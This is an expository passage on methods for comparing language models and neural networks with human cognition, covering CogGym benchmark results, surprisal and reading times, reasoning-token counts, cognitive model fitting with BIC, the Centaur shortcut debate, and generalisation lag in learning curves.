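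A model can match every average and still fail to reproduce how people respond. Suppose people's average ratings for three drivers are 20, 50 and 80, but half the people give the second driver 20 and half give him 80. A model that outputs 20, 50 and 80 in every run has a perfect R² against the averages, yet its rating for the second driver is one that no person chose. Someone who used the model to predict a jury's reaction would expect mild agreement instead of a split.

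Researchers detect this by comparing whole distributions of responses. For ratings, they can use the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance responses would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each of the model's ratings of 50 would have to move 30 points, to either 20 or 80, so the distance is 30 points, or 0.30 of the scale. Multiple-choice answers have no such scale, so researchers can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If people split evenly between two options and a model always picks the first, the divergence is about 0.31.

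Neither number means much without a reference, because human data are noisy too. Researchers therefore estimate a human reliability ceiling. They split the participants into two random halves, compare the halves as they would compare a model with people, and average the result over many splits. Each half is smaller than the full sample and therefore noisier, so they correct the correlation r between halves with the Spearman–Brown formula:

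corrected r = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.90 between halves of the sample becomes about 0.95. This ceiling is a reference point rather than a strict limit, because a model's averages may not contain the sampling noise that a second group of people would add. It also describes agreement between groups, and a single participant usually matches the average of the others much less well than one half of the sample matches the other.

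### CogGym: 258 experiments and 50 models

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 258 experiments from 100 published papers by more than 30 laboratories. Most of the experiments concern common-sense reasoning, including judgements about other people's beliefs, causes, moral questions, the meaning of remarks and the movement of objects.

An AI system translated each experiment into a common format, and a researcher compared the result with the original and asked for corrections until the two matched. The resulting file produced a web page for human participants and a prompt for models, so both groups received matching instructions and response options. Wu and colleagues gave the experiments to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, with ten runs per trial.

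| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's R² | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human reference for R² | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Best model's distribution distance | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Human reference for distance | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

When Wu and colleagues ran a model repeatedly, its answers hardly varied, so they asked each model to state a distribution over the response options and measured how far that distribution was from the human responses. A small distance shows that a model can describe how opinions are spread, but not that repeated runs of the model would produce that spread.

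Averages hide large differences between experiments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell below the human reference in 94% of the experiments, but it matched people almost perfectly in some and hardly at all in others, even within the same paper. It scored lowest on physical reasoning, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble perceiving moving scenes, following objects through them, or handling such long inputs. A low score on video is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons differently about physics, because it may not have perceived the events correctly.

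Larger models matched people better. Among models with published weights, the correlation between size and R² was 0.81 for both text and video and slightly lower for images. Newer models also did better, but they tend to be larger. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for size, release date made no clear difference to R² for text or images and only a small one for video. This analysis cannot separate the effect of size from that of training data, since developers usually train larger models on more data.

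Over the same two years, models improved much faster on tests of mathematics, science and programming than in their resemblance to people. Wu and colleagues think this is because training works better in subjects where a program can check the answers. A developer can automatically reward a model for a correct proof, but not for assigning as much blame as people would.

### Does a low score mean a real difference?

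Wu and colleagues tested three other possible explanations for the gap, including unreliable human data and changes to the experiments introduced by translation. They drew 15 experiments at random and ran the translated versions with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap is therefore real in these experiments, but smaller than the main results suggest. New participants, tested years later on a different website, match the original participants less closely than two halves of one sample match each other. They are the more relevant benchmark for a model, because its results are also compared with those of the original participants.

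Models might also have seen the published experiments during training. Without internet access, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title of the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Models that came closer to the right title for an experiment did not match people significantly better on it. This doesn't rule out contamination, because a model can learn results without being able to reproduce the paper's title. But contamination usually raises scores, so it is unlikely to explain low ones.

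The third possibility is that models differ from people because they reason better. Only 11 of the experiments came with accuracy figures. On these, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini also resembled people more on the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs, the opposite of what we would expect if better reasoning caused the differences. Eleven experiments are too few to rule out this explanation for all subjects, but most of the other experiments have no correct answer, so a model can't be more accurate than people on them.

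CogGym has further limits. Its results don't cover models released after April 2026. Participants and models answer each question once, so there are no repeated games or conversations. The human references come only from the 179 experiments with enough individual data. R² also averages over the conditions that the original psychologists designed to distinguish between explanations. In a study of how people infer the goals of others, a model's answers might reflect what someone wants but not how much effort it takes them, and a single R² would not show which part was missing. CogGym also does not analyse response times.

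### Reading times and misleading sentences

Reading offers a detailed record of processing, because the eyes stop on difficult words and sometimes jump back. A language model provides a prediction of that difficulty through a word's surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. According to surprisal theory, the effort of processing a word depends only on its surprisal.

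Garden-path sentences are a hard test of the theory because they lead readers towards the wrong structure. In "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation", most people first take "the file" to be what the suspect changed. The word "deserves" shows that this is wrong. A comma after "changed" prevents the mistake, so researchers can measure the mistake's effect by comparing the two versions.

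In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of 368 people as they read misleading sentences mixed with ordinary ones. They calculated surprisal with 409 language models, counting each checkpoint saved during training as a separate model. For each model, they estimated from the ordinary sentences how much reading slows per bit of surprisal, then applied that estimate to the misleading sentences. If surprisal explains all difficulty, the same relationship should hold for both kinds of sentence.

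When readers continued forward, they spent 17 milliseconds longer on the revealing word than in the clear version, close to the 12 milliseconds predicted by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The match is approximate because the human estimate is uncertain, with a plausible range from 6 to 27 milliseconds. But in sentences such as "The suspect sent the file deserves further investigation", the slowdown on the word after "deserves" was three times what GPT-2 predicted.

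The relationship did not hold when readers went back to earlier words. They jumped back from the revealing word 92% more often than in the clear version, while the largest increase any model predicted was 8%. When they went back, they took 313 milliseconds longer to get past the word, compared with a predicted 29 milliseconds. At the next word, the delay was 584 milliseconds, and the prediction was again 29.

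Timkey and colleagues also ruled out a steeper relationship between surprisal and difficulty. They compared words with the same surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. When readers went back to reread, they took about 0.8 seconds to get past such a word in ordinary sentences but over 1.8 seconds in misleading ones. A formula that uses surprisal alone would predict the same time for both. Larger models did not help, because they predicted smaller effects. Models that forget earlier words or track only a few possible sentence structures did not help either.

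The results suggest that people's expectations about the next word resemble those of language models, but that people also do something else when their first reading of a sentence fails, probably rebuilding its structure. *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (Paape, Linzen and Vasishth, 2026) likewise concludes that surprisal alone does not explain reading difficulty, using a model of several hidden processes applied to four ways of measuring reading.

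Another possibility is that existing models assign the wrong probabilities. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, argue that a language model can produce surprisals that account for the slowdowns. Surprisal theory could therefore still be right, but the probabilities of a model that fits the data need not match people's expectations. The model would also have to raise the surprisal of the revealing word enough to explain the long delays without predicting too much slowing when readers continue forward.

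Surprisal describes a language model's output, not how much computation the model does. A standard language model does about the same amount for "deserves" in both versions of the sentence. The eye-tracking study therefore tests whether next-word prediction can explain human reading, but it does not show what procedure the language models use to understand the sentences.

### Token counts and solution times

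Models that write out their reasoning vary their effort, which can be measured by counting the tokens they write. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that this count predicts how long people take. The relationship held both within and between types of problem. Within a type, the model wrote more on items that took people longer. Of the seven types, arithmetic required the least effort from both people and models, and ARC puzzles required the most, according to MIT's *The cost of thinking*. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found a similar relationship for three models that judged online posts. Both people and models put in more effort when the posts were the same in the most important respects, which left fewer obvious reasons for a decision.

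Problem length alone could produce such results, because longer problems take people longer to read and may also lead models to write more. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, the correlation between problem length and human response time was 0.669. If token counts correlated with length just as strongly, length alone would produce a correlation of about 0.45 between token counts and response times. The study therefore removed the part of each measure that length could predict and correlated what remained. The relationship persisted and was very clear for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

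Even then, the correlation shows only that the same items are demanding for people and models. Times can rule out a strategy that predicts the wrong pattern, but many strategies may predict the right one. They distinguish Anna's step-by-step addition from Ben's formula, for example. But someone who pairs the smallest number with the largest and then adds up the pairs would, like Anna, take longer as n grows. That person's times would correlate almost perfectly with Anna's, although their procedures differ.

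People and models also differ in when they stop. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that models write more on items they get wrong, while people spend less time on the ones they get wrong. A person may give up on a hard problem and guess, while a model may keep going and still get it wrong. An overall correlation in effort can hide this difference, so researchers should also compare right and wrong answers separately.

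It is also unclear how well token counts measure effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) changed the effort setting of two GPT-OSS models and found that their token counts followed human times equally well at every setting. The paper calls the count a coarse measure, since a model may do more useful work on one token than on another. Critics have asked whether the written reasoning reflects real effort or is partly for show. In a published reply, de Varda argues that the length of the text can account for the effort of human thinking even if the text does not faithfully describe the model's computation. That is a reasonable defence of using length to predict human times, but if the text may be unfaithful, it is not good evidence of the strategy behind the answer.

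Researchers can also predict response times without any written reasoning. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* used Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in psychology experiments. It measured how evenly Centaur spread probability over the possible responses, on the principle that people decide more slowly when several options are plausible. In an analysis of nearly 4 million response times, this measure explained 87% of the variance, compared with 75% for the original language model and 77% for conventional cognitive models. These percentages include variance explained by differences between groups of responses, which the regressions estimated separately, so the gaps between the percentages are more informative than their absolute size. The measure indicates which decisions will be slow but doesn't identify the steps that slow them down.

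## Fitting cognitive models to find the strategy

To find the strategy behind a learner's answers, researchers can write each candidate strategy as a cognitive model that gives a probability for every possible response. They fit each model by adjusting its free parameters until it predicts the learner's answers as well as it can. They then compare the models' predictions, with a penalty for free parameters, and use simulated learners with known strategies to check that the comparison picks the right one.

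The rule-plus-exception task suits this method well. Learners sort eight items into two categories. The items have three features with two possible values each, and a rule about a single feature gives the right category for six items but the wrong one for the other two. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of bugs that differed in their wings, body pattern and antennae. For example, bugs with round wings might be good and bugs with double wings bad, except that the categories are reversed for the two bugs with striped bodies and long antennae. A learner who follows "rule only" looks just at the wings and gets both exceptions wrong, while one who follows "rule plus exceptions" gets all eight bugs right.

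Rubruck and colleagues listed ten strategies. Besides these two, a learner could apply the wing rule in reverse, judge by the body or the antennae in either direction, always answer "good", always answer "bad", or guess.

### From answers to a likelihood

Two invented learners each complete 48 trials in which every bug appears six times, so 36 trials show rule-following bugs and 12 show exceptions. Learner A gets 33 of the 36 and 3 of the 12 right, while learner B gets 27 and 9 right, so both score 75%.

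"Rule only" predicts a wrong answer on every exception, so A's nine errors there count as matches. A's answers match "rule only" on 33 + 9 = 42 trials and "rule plus exceptions" on 33 + 3 = 36. B's answers match "rule only" on 27 + 3 = 30 trials and "rule plus exceptions" on 27 + 9 = 36.

Neither strategy predicts all of either learner's answers, so taken literally, both are impossible. To allow for slips, researchers add a lapse rate, ε, the share of trials on which they assume the learner responds at random instead of following the strategy. With two possible answers, a random response matches the strategy half the time:

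P(match) = (1 − ε) + ε/2 = 1 − ε/2

The likelihood, L, is the probability that the model gives to the learner's whole series of answers. If k of n answers match, its logarithm is:

ln L = k × ln(1 − ε/2) + (n − k) × ln(ε/2)

Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the ε that makes this number as large as possible. Here, that is the ε for which the predicted share of matches equals the observed share. For A under "rule only", the observed share is 42/48 = 0.875, so ε = 0.25. The log likelihood is 42 × ln 0.875 + 6 × ln 0.125 ≈ −5.6 − 12.5 = −18.1.

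### The penalty for free parameters

A model with more adjustable numbers can fit almost any data better, including random slips that will not recur. The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, therefore adds a penalty for each of them:

BIC = −2 ln L + (number of free parameters) × ln n

Lower values are better. Each strategy has one free parameter, the lapse rate, which costs ln 48 ≈ 3.9. Guessing has none.

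| Learner and strategy | Matches | Lapse rate | −2 ln L | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rule only | 42 | 0.25 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| A, rule plus exceptions | 36 | 0.50 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| B, rule only | 30 | 0.75 | 63.5 | 67.4 |
| B, rule plus exceptions | 36 | 0.50 | 54.0 | 57.9 |
| Either learner, guessing | – | – | 66.5 | 66.5 |

A probably follows the rule alone, while B has learned something about the exceptions but applies it unreliably. A's answers are about 7,400 times as probable under "rule only" as under "rule plus exceptions". B's answers are about 120 times as probable under "rule plus exceptions" as under "rule only", which fits them worse than guessing does.

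The penalty doesn't affect the comparison between these two strategies, because both have one parameter. It does matter for a version of "rule only" that gives A one lapse rate for ordinary bugs and another for exceptions. This model fits A slightly better, with −2 ln L falling from 36.2 to 34.1, but the second parameter adds 3.9 to the penalty. The BIC rises from 40.0 to 41.9, which favors the simpler model.

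Rubruck and colleagues applied the same comparison to 207 people and to small neural networks, one for each person's sequence of trials. They defined the lapse rate as the share of answers that disagree with the strategy. This is half the rate used here, but the BIC is the same. The comparison is conservative because a strategy must match at least 31 of 48 answers to beat guessing.

### Checking the method on simulated learners

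A low BIC is informative only if the method can recover known strategies. Researchers test this by simulating learners who follow each strategy, fitting all the models to the simulated answers, and counting how often the model of the true strategy has the lowest BIC.

Suppose a simulated learner follows "rule plus exceptions" with B's lapse rate of 0.50, which gives it a 75% chance of getting each exception right. Only the exceptions distinguish the two main strategies, so "rule plus exceptions" fits better than "rule only" whenever the learner gets more than half of them right. This happens about 95% of the time with 12 exception trials but only 74% of the time with four, where most of the remaining cases are ties.

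The final test in the bug experiment had 16 trials, only four of them exceptions, and Rubruck and colleagues warn that their classifications are less reliable there. They did not classify blocks without exceptions, because "rule only" and "rule plus exceptions" predict the same answers in those blocks.

Response times, which were not used in the fitting, provide another check on these classifications. People classified as following "rule plus exceptions" took longer over exceptions than over other bugs, as we would expect if they had to recall a special case. They also slowed down more on exceptions than people classified under any other strategy did.

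### Reading off learning rates, exploration and attitudes to risk

Many strategies involve quantities that vary from learner to learner. Someone choosing between two slot machines might keep an estimate of what each pays and update it after every payout:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, sets how much one payout counts. If the estimate is 50 and the machine pays 100, a learner with α = 0.2 raises the estimate to 60, and a learner with α = 0.8 raises it to 90. A second equation turns the estimates for machines 1 and 2 into a probability of choosing machine 1:

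P(machine 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (estimate 1 − estimate 2)))

With estimates of 60 and 50, a learner with s = 0.1 chooses the better machine 73% of the time, while one with s = 0 chooses at random. A learner with a lower s therefore more often explores the machine that seems worse.

A model can represent a learner's attitude to risk by valuing a payout of x points as x^r. Suppose the learner chooses between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points. With r = 1, the gamble is worth 3.2 and the certain option 3, so the learner prefers the gamble. With r = 0.5, the gamble is worth 1.6 and the certain option about 1.73, so the learner prefers the certain option. Researchers look for the values of α, s and r that make the learner's actual choices most probable.

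Different values of α and s can produce the same choices. Suppose both estimates start at 0 and machine 1 then pays 100. A learner with α = 0.2 and s = 0.05 has a 73% chance of choosing machine 1 next, and so does a learner with α = 0.5 and s = 0.02. Later choices usually distinguish the two learners, but researchers should confirm this by simulating learners with known values and checking that the fit returns those values.

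The same procedure works for language models, which receive the task as text. An early example is *CogBench* (2024), in which Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues gave seven psychology experiments to 35 language models. They calculated ten measures of behaviour, including learning rate, exploration and risk taking. Some of these were fitted parameters, and others were simpler statistics.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to recent language models. Players saw four buttons that flashed red or green. One flashed red 90% of the time and the other three 50%. Players had between 2 and 15 rounds to press buttons, some of which were temporarily unavailable, and then had to name the biased one. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and each language model played at least 1,400 in text form.

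An ideal player uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each button is to be the biased one. If button A has flashed red twice and nobody has pressed the others, the probability for A is 0.9² / (0.9² + 3 × 0.5²) ≈ 52%. Guiomar and colleagues fitted parameters that describe departures from this ideal. A memory parameter sets whether recent evidence counts more or less than early evidence. A sharpness parameter sets how consistently the player chooses the most probable button. In this example, a player with perfect memory and no bias names A 52% of the time at a sharpness of 1, 78% of the time at 2, and always at very high values. Other parameters cover favourite buttons, repeated presses of the same button and attempts to press unavailable ones.

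People identified the biased button in about 61% of games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, one of the best models. An ideal player would do so in 67.8%. Guiomar and colleagues split the shortfall into two parts by calculating how well each player would have done by reasoning perfectly about the same evidence. People lost 1.5 percentage points by pressing uninformative buttons and 5.8 by misjudging the evidence. Models that reasoned at length before answering had similar scores, but on average they lost more by pressing uninformative buttons (5.1 points) than by misjudging the evidence (2.9).

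The fitted parameters suggest that longer reasoning helped by generally bringing the models' memory parameter closer to the ideal and making their final choices less random. It had less effect on how they picked buttons to press. Games simulated from the fitted models reproduced differences between players in both kinds of loss, with correlations of 0.75 for choosing buttons and 0.95 for judging evidence. The parameters also passed a recovery test, though the memory parameter was unreliable for players who answered almost at random, because their choices contained little information about how they remembered the evidence.

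### Does a parameter mean the same thing in a machine?

A fitted parameter describes how choices depend on evidence but does not identify the cause. A person who gives little weight to early results may have forgotten them. Researchers can test this by showing people a running list of results. If the fitted forgetting disappears, memory was probably the cause. If a language model has the same memory parameter value but still has every earlier round in its input, it cannot have forgotten the results in this way. The cause must be something else, perhaps how it combines them.

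Lapse rates have a similar problem. In people, they partly reflect inattention and wrong key presses. In a language model, they depend partly on how much randomness the researcher allows in token selection. If the researcher sets the model to always give its most probable answer, a fitted lapse rate of 25% means that the proposed strategy describes the model wrongly on some items, not that the model made random slips.

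Guiomar and colleagues looked inside an open OpenAI model for activity that matched their fitted parameters. In an example game, the evidence first favoured one button and then another. The model's internal activity shifted between the two when it reasoned at length but stayed with the first when it reasoned briefly, as the parameters had predicted. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, and they did not alter the activity to see whether the model's choices would change.

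### Centaur: one model for 160 experiments

The models described so far each cover one kind of task, but Centaur, which the previous section discussed for its predictions of response times, covers far more. Its developers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, written out as text. They kept the original weights fixed and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the total. They trained the model to predict only people's choices, not the rest of the text.

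*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, July 2025) measures success by negative log likelihood, which is −ln of the probability the model assigned to what the person actually did, averaged over all choices. A perfect score is zero, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur's developers tested it on participants whose data they had kept out of training, and then on experiments that differed from those in Psych-101.

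| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models psychologists had written for each task. It did better than these models in all but one experiment.

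Predicting a person's next choice is easier when the model is given all their earlier ones. The developers therefore also had Centaur play whole sessions, basing each choice on its own earlier ones instead of a person's. In a game with two slot machines, it scored an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people.

In another task, players choose a spaceship, land on a planet and look for treasure. Some people repeat choices that led to treasure, others work out which spaceship usually flies to the better planet, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated sessions showed the same range. Centaur also predicted people's choices in economic games with 64% accuracy, but an artificial player's choices with only 35%. This suggests it had learned something specific to human behaviour.

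### The dispute over shortcuts

Critics suspect that Centaur relies on a shortcut, a strategy that works on the usual test items by using a feature the test was not meant to measure. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) separated information about the task from the record of a person's earlier choices. Centaur still predicted better than the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed all information about the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when it lacked the record of earlier choices.

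Earlier choices can be enough to predict a person's next choice fairly well, without any information about the options. If someone presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials, a program that uses only this habit can achieve an average negative log likelihood of 0.50, which is better than the 0.56 that the cognitive models averaged on Psych-101.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. They changed its input in three ways:

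- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J at every choice, whatever else the text contained.
- They removed everything except the sequence of choices.

Centaur still outperformed the cognitive models on all four tasks without the instructions and with the misleading ones. Given only the choices, it outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

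The result with choices alone is the strongest evidence for this conclusion. The other two are harder to interpret. In one task, people decide which trees to plant, and the description of each trial includes how many points the other decision would have earned. A model can infer much of the task from that.

The misleading order to always press J also conflicts with Centaur's training, which rewarded predicting people's choices. The text after the order showed a participant who sometimes pressed another key, so an accurate predictor should disregard the order. Centaur's predictions of the first choice in each session, when the text contains no earlier choices, would be a fairer test of whether it uses the instructions.

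Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than in any of the three altered conditions. Liu and Ding accept that it remains sensitive to context, but suggest that familiar-looking text may have helped. They also say their results do not invalidate the general approach.

Other critics, reported in Science (2025), object that Centaur can recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman speed. A good model of human memory should fail where human memory fails, so these objections concern Centaur's account of the mind even if its average predictions are accurate. Some of the researchers in the article still saw value in the Psych-101 data.

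Guiomar and colleagues tested Centaur models on a new task, the button game. The models played at near-chance level, no better than comparable Llama models, and their fitted parameters were far from people's. These results count against the broadest claims about generalisation, though results from one new task cannot invalidate the successful predictions on others.

Centaur's simulated sessions count against the simplest version of the shortcut objection. In the spaceship task, both ways of learning depend on where the treasure turned up, so a model that attended only to its own earlier key presses could not reproduce either. Centaur could still use patterns in key presses as an additional cue when it sees a real person's choices.

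### What smaller models add

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 language models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion weights, on Psych-101. Size made little difference when the models were tested on new participants in experiments they had seen in training. Further training improved the score of a model with 0.6 billion weights from 0.731 to 0.528 (lower is better), close to the 0.524 of a reproduced Centaur. A model with 14 billion weights scored only 0.019 better than the smaller model. When Oh and Gobet increased the number of added weights they trained, the model with 0.6 billion weights matched Centaur.

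Larger models had a clear advantage on 18 experiments outside Psych-101. Only three of the 14 trained models predicted these experiments better than the best language model without the extra training. Much of what the small models learned from Psych-101 therefore applied only to experiments like those in it.

Oh and Gobet also tested the shortcut objection on about 30 experiments, many more than the critics had used. They kept the choices but replaced the details of each trial, such as the size of a shape or the number of points, with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of the information the models had gained from training and made their predictions worse than guessing, which can happen when a model confidently favours the wrong answers.

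Shuffling earlier trials made no difference in an experiment with independent trials, but it did in one where a person's responses determined what came next. A model that relied on simple runs of key presses would have performed worse after shuffling in both experiments.

These results make it unlikely that earlier choices alone explain the success of this kind of model. But Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models, not Centaur, and some of the drop in performance may have occurred only because the placeholders made the text unfamiliar. Their results are also compatible with Liu and Ding's, because earlier choices can be enough to beat a cognitive model on some tasks even if models trained on Psych-101 use trial details on most of them.

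### Predicting choices and explaining them

If Centaur predicted learner A's answers as well as "rule only" does, it would be just as useful for guessing A's next answer. But "rule only" also specifies that A looks at the wings and ignores everything else, so it predicts that A will have to guess if someone hides the wings. Centaur might make the same prediction, but researchers would have to run it to find out, and they still would not know why it made that prediction.

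Shah and colleagues distinguish models that explain behaviour from proxies that only reproduce it. They still consider breadth a strength, with Centaur as an example, because a good fit across many related tasks is less likely to be a coincidence.

Oh and Gobet accept that models like theirs explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice. They propose using such models to estimate how predictable the choices are. If a cognitive model predicts as well as a network trained on a very large dataset, there may be little left to explain. If it predicts much worse, people are probably doing something systematic that the cognitive model leaves out. They cite a network trained on about 13,000 choices between risky options, which found regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. They trust such estimates from Psych-101 models only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

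### Strategies missing from the list

The main limit of model fitting is that it can only find strategies someone has included as candidates. For example, instead of using the rule, Learner B may have memorised four of the eight bugs, including one exception, and guessed on the rest. On average, such a learner gets 18 + 9 = 27 ordinary trials and 6 + 3 = 9 exception trials right, which exactly matches B's results. If memorisation isn't a candidate, the comparison will still select "rule plus exceptions" with a lapse rate of 0.50, because BIC only compares the candidates with each other and doesn't test whether any of them describes the learner well.

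Researchers can detect this by looking at the errors on each bug separately. If B follows "rule plus exceptions" and slips at random, the errors should be spread over all eight bugs. If B has memorised four, all the errors will fall on the other four. Researchers who see this second pattern should test it on a new block of trials, because it is easy to find four bugs that fit after seeing the answers.

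A model that predicts people's choices well can also reveal a strategy that researchers have missed. Centaur's developers examined a study in which people chose between two products rated by four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. The developers scored this strategy with the AIC, a relative of the BIC that adds a penalty of 2 points per parameter. Its AIC of 181.7 was better than that of any strategy in the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

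The developers then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the new strategy had not. In these cases, people had preferred a product that had fewer positive ratings but was recommended by a more reliable expert. The developers therefore replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average of both considerations. The revised strategy lowered the AIC to 71.7, which matches Centaur, and people can read and test it.

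Language models can also add candidate models to the list directly. Oh and Gobet describe a system by Rmus and colleagues in which language models write cognitive models as computer programs. Some of these programs predicted people's behavior as well as or better than Centaur and the best handwritten models. Even so, different strategies may make the same predictions for the items tested, and a longer list does not help to choose between them.

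## Comparing learning curves

A learning curve plots accuracy against the amount of training. When several strategies fit a learner's final answers equally well, the curve can help researchers work out which one the learner used. To compare people's curves with networks', researchers need to record accuracy on the training items, accuracy on new items, and the number of examples seen so far, including repeats, at every stage.

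A final score on new items doesn't show how the first two are related. Suppose two learners sort pictures into three categories. In every round, they train on the same 100 pictures and then take a test with 100 new ones.

| Round | A, training | A, new | B, training | B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 35% | 35% | 34% |
| 2 | 55% | 54% | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 64% | 65% | 80% | 60% |
| 4 | 71% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
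| 5 | 76% | 75% | 95% | 70% |

A and B both peak at 75% on new pictures. A does about equally well on training and new pictures throughout, while B masters the training pictures long before it can sort new ones. In round 5, B improves on the training pictures but gets worse on the new ones. This is overfitting, in which a learner picks up peculiarities of its training examples that don't apply elsewhere.

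Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, call the average gap the generalisation lag:

lag = sum of (training accuracy − test accuracy) over the included rounds / number of included rounds

A round counts only if training accuracy is significantly above chance and test accuracy has not yet started to fall. For A, rounds 2 to 5 count, with gaps of 1, −1, 1 and 1 percentage points, so the lag is 0.005. For B, rounds 2 to 4 count, with gaps of 15, 20 and 15 points, so the lag is 0.167.

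### Learning to recognise invented objects

Huber and colleagues wanted to follow people and networks from the point where neither knew anything about a category, so they generated new three-dimensional objects with a program that simulates growth and evolution. One ancestor shape produced three parents, and each parent's 100 descendants formed a category with an invented name (Lauz, Puns or Eulf). Members of a category resembled one another but shared no single defining feature. People struggled to learn the categories in a pretest, so the researchers kept only the half of each category whose members looked most alike.

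Each of the six rounds began with the same 36 training pictures, which showed six objects per category from two angles. A test with 51 new pictures followed. Twenty-four pictures showed a training object from a new angle, and 27 showed an unfamiliar object. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by visual noise, and then chose a category. During training, they found out whether they were right and, if not, what the correct category was. They got no feedback during the tests, to match the networks, whose weights don't change during a test.

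Six image classifiers received the same pictures and correct answers. Three were older designs (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) and three were newer (ConvNeXt, EfficientNet and a vision transformer). All had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which served as a rough substitute for an adult's visual experience. Huber and colleagues trained each network on the new objects 20 times.

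| | Training pictures | New pictures | Generalisation lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 75% | 0.002 |
| Older networks | 92% | 75% | 0.107 to 0.232 |
| Newer networks | 96% | 83% | 0.048 to 0.251 |

The accuracies are from the last round for people and from the best round for networks. ConvNeXt had the smallest lag of any network. EfficientNet had the largest, which the paper gives as 0.251 in one place and 0.256 in another. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted its lag.

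Huber and colleagues also measured data efficiency, the gain in test accuracy from one round to the next divided by the number of training pictures. People started at an assumed 33% and gained 42 points over 216 presentations, or about 0.19 points per presentation. The networks' efficiency was similar, and *Immediate generalisation in humans but a generalisation lag in deep neural networks*, a conference version of the study, adds that the networks sometimes did better than people. The average over all rounds depends only on the final test score, so the values for individual rounds are more informative. They show that people and networks also improved at a similar pace.

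Huber and colleagues infer from these results that networks first learn features specific to the training pictures and only later generalise, whereas people learn in a generalisable way from the start.

### Does the lag reflect better generalisation?

People were no better than the older networks at sorting new pictures, and worse than the newer ones. Their lag between seen and new pictures was small because they also did worse on the seen ones. Poor memory could explain this, since it is hard to remember 36 similar shapes after seeing each for a fraction of a second, while a network can store them easily. Researchers could test this by showing people each picture for several seconds. If a lag then appeared, the original difference between people and networks would have had more to do with memorising than with generalising.

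The timing of the measurements also makes the lag look smaller. Training accuracy is an average over a whole round, while the test comes at the end, when the learner has had more practice. People gained about 7 points per round, so this could hide a gap of 3 or 4 points. Consistent with that, people scored 3.6 points higher on training pictures than on new ones in round 6, so an average lag of 0.002 implies that they scored slightly lower on training pictures in the earlier rounds. The timing probably hides part of the networks' lag too. The contrast between people and networks therefore still holds, but the evidence that people generalise immediately is weaker than a lag of 0.002 suggests.

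The human sample was only seven people. Huber and colleagues recruited 12 but excluded one who started above chance and four who showed no clear learning. A rough calculation that treats all the answers as independent gives the human lag a margin of error of about ±0.035. ConvNeXt's lag of 0.048 is just outside that range, and the other five networks' lags are well outside it. The exclusions matter more for data efficiency, because including people who learned little would have lowered the human average.

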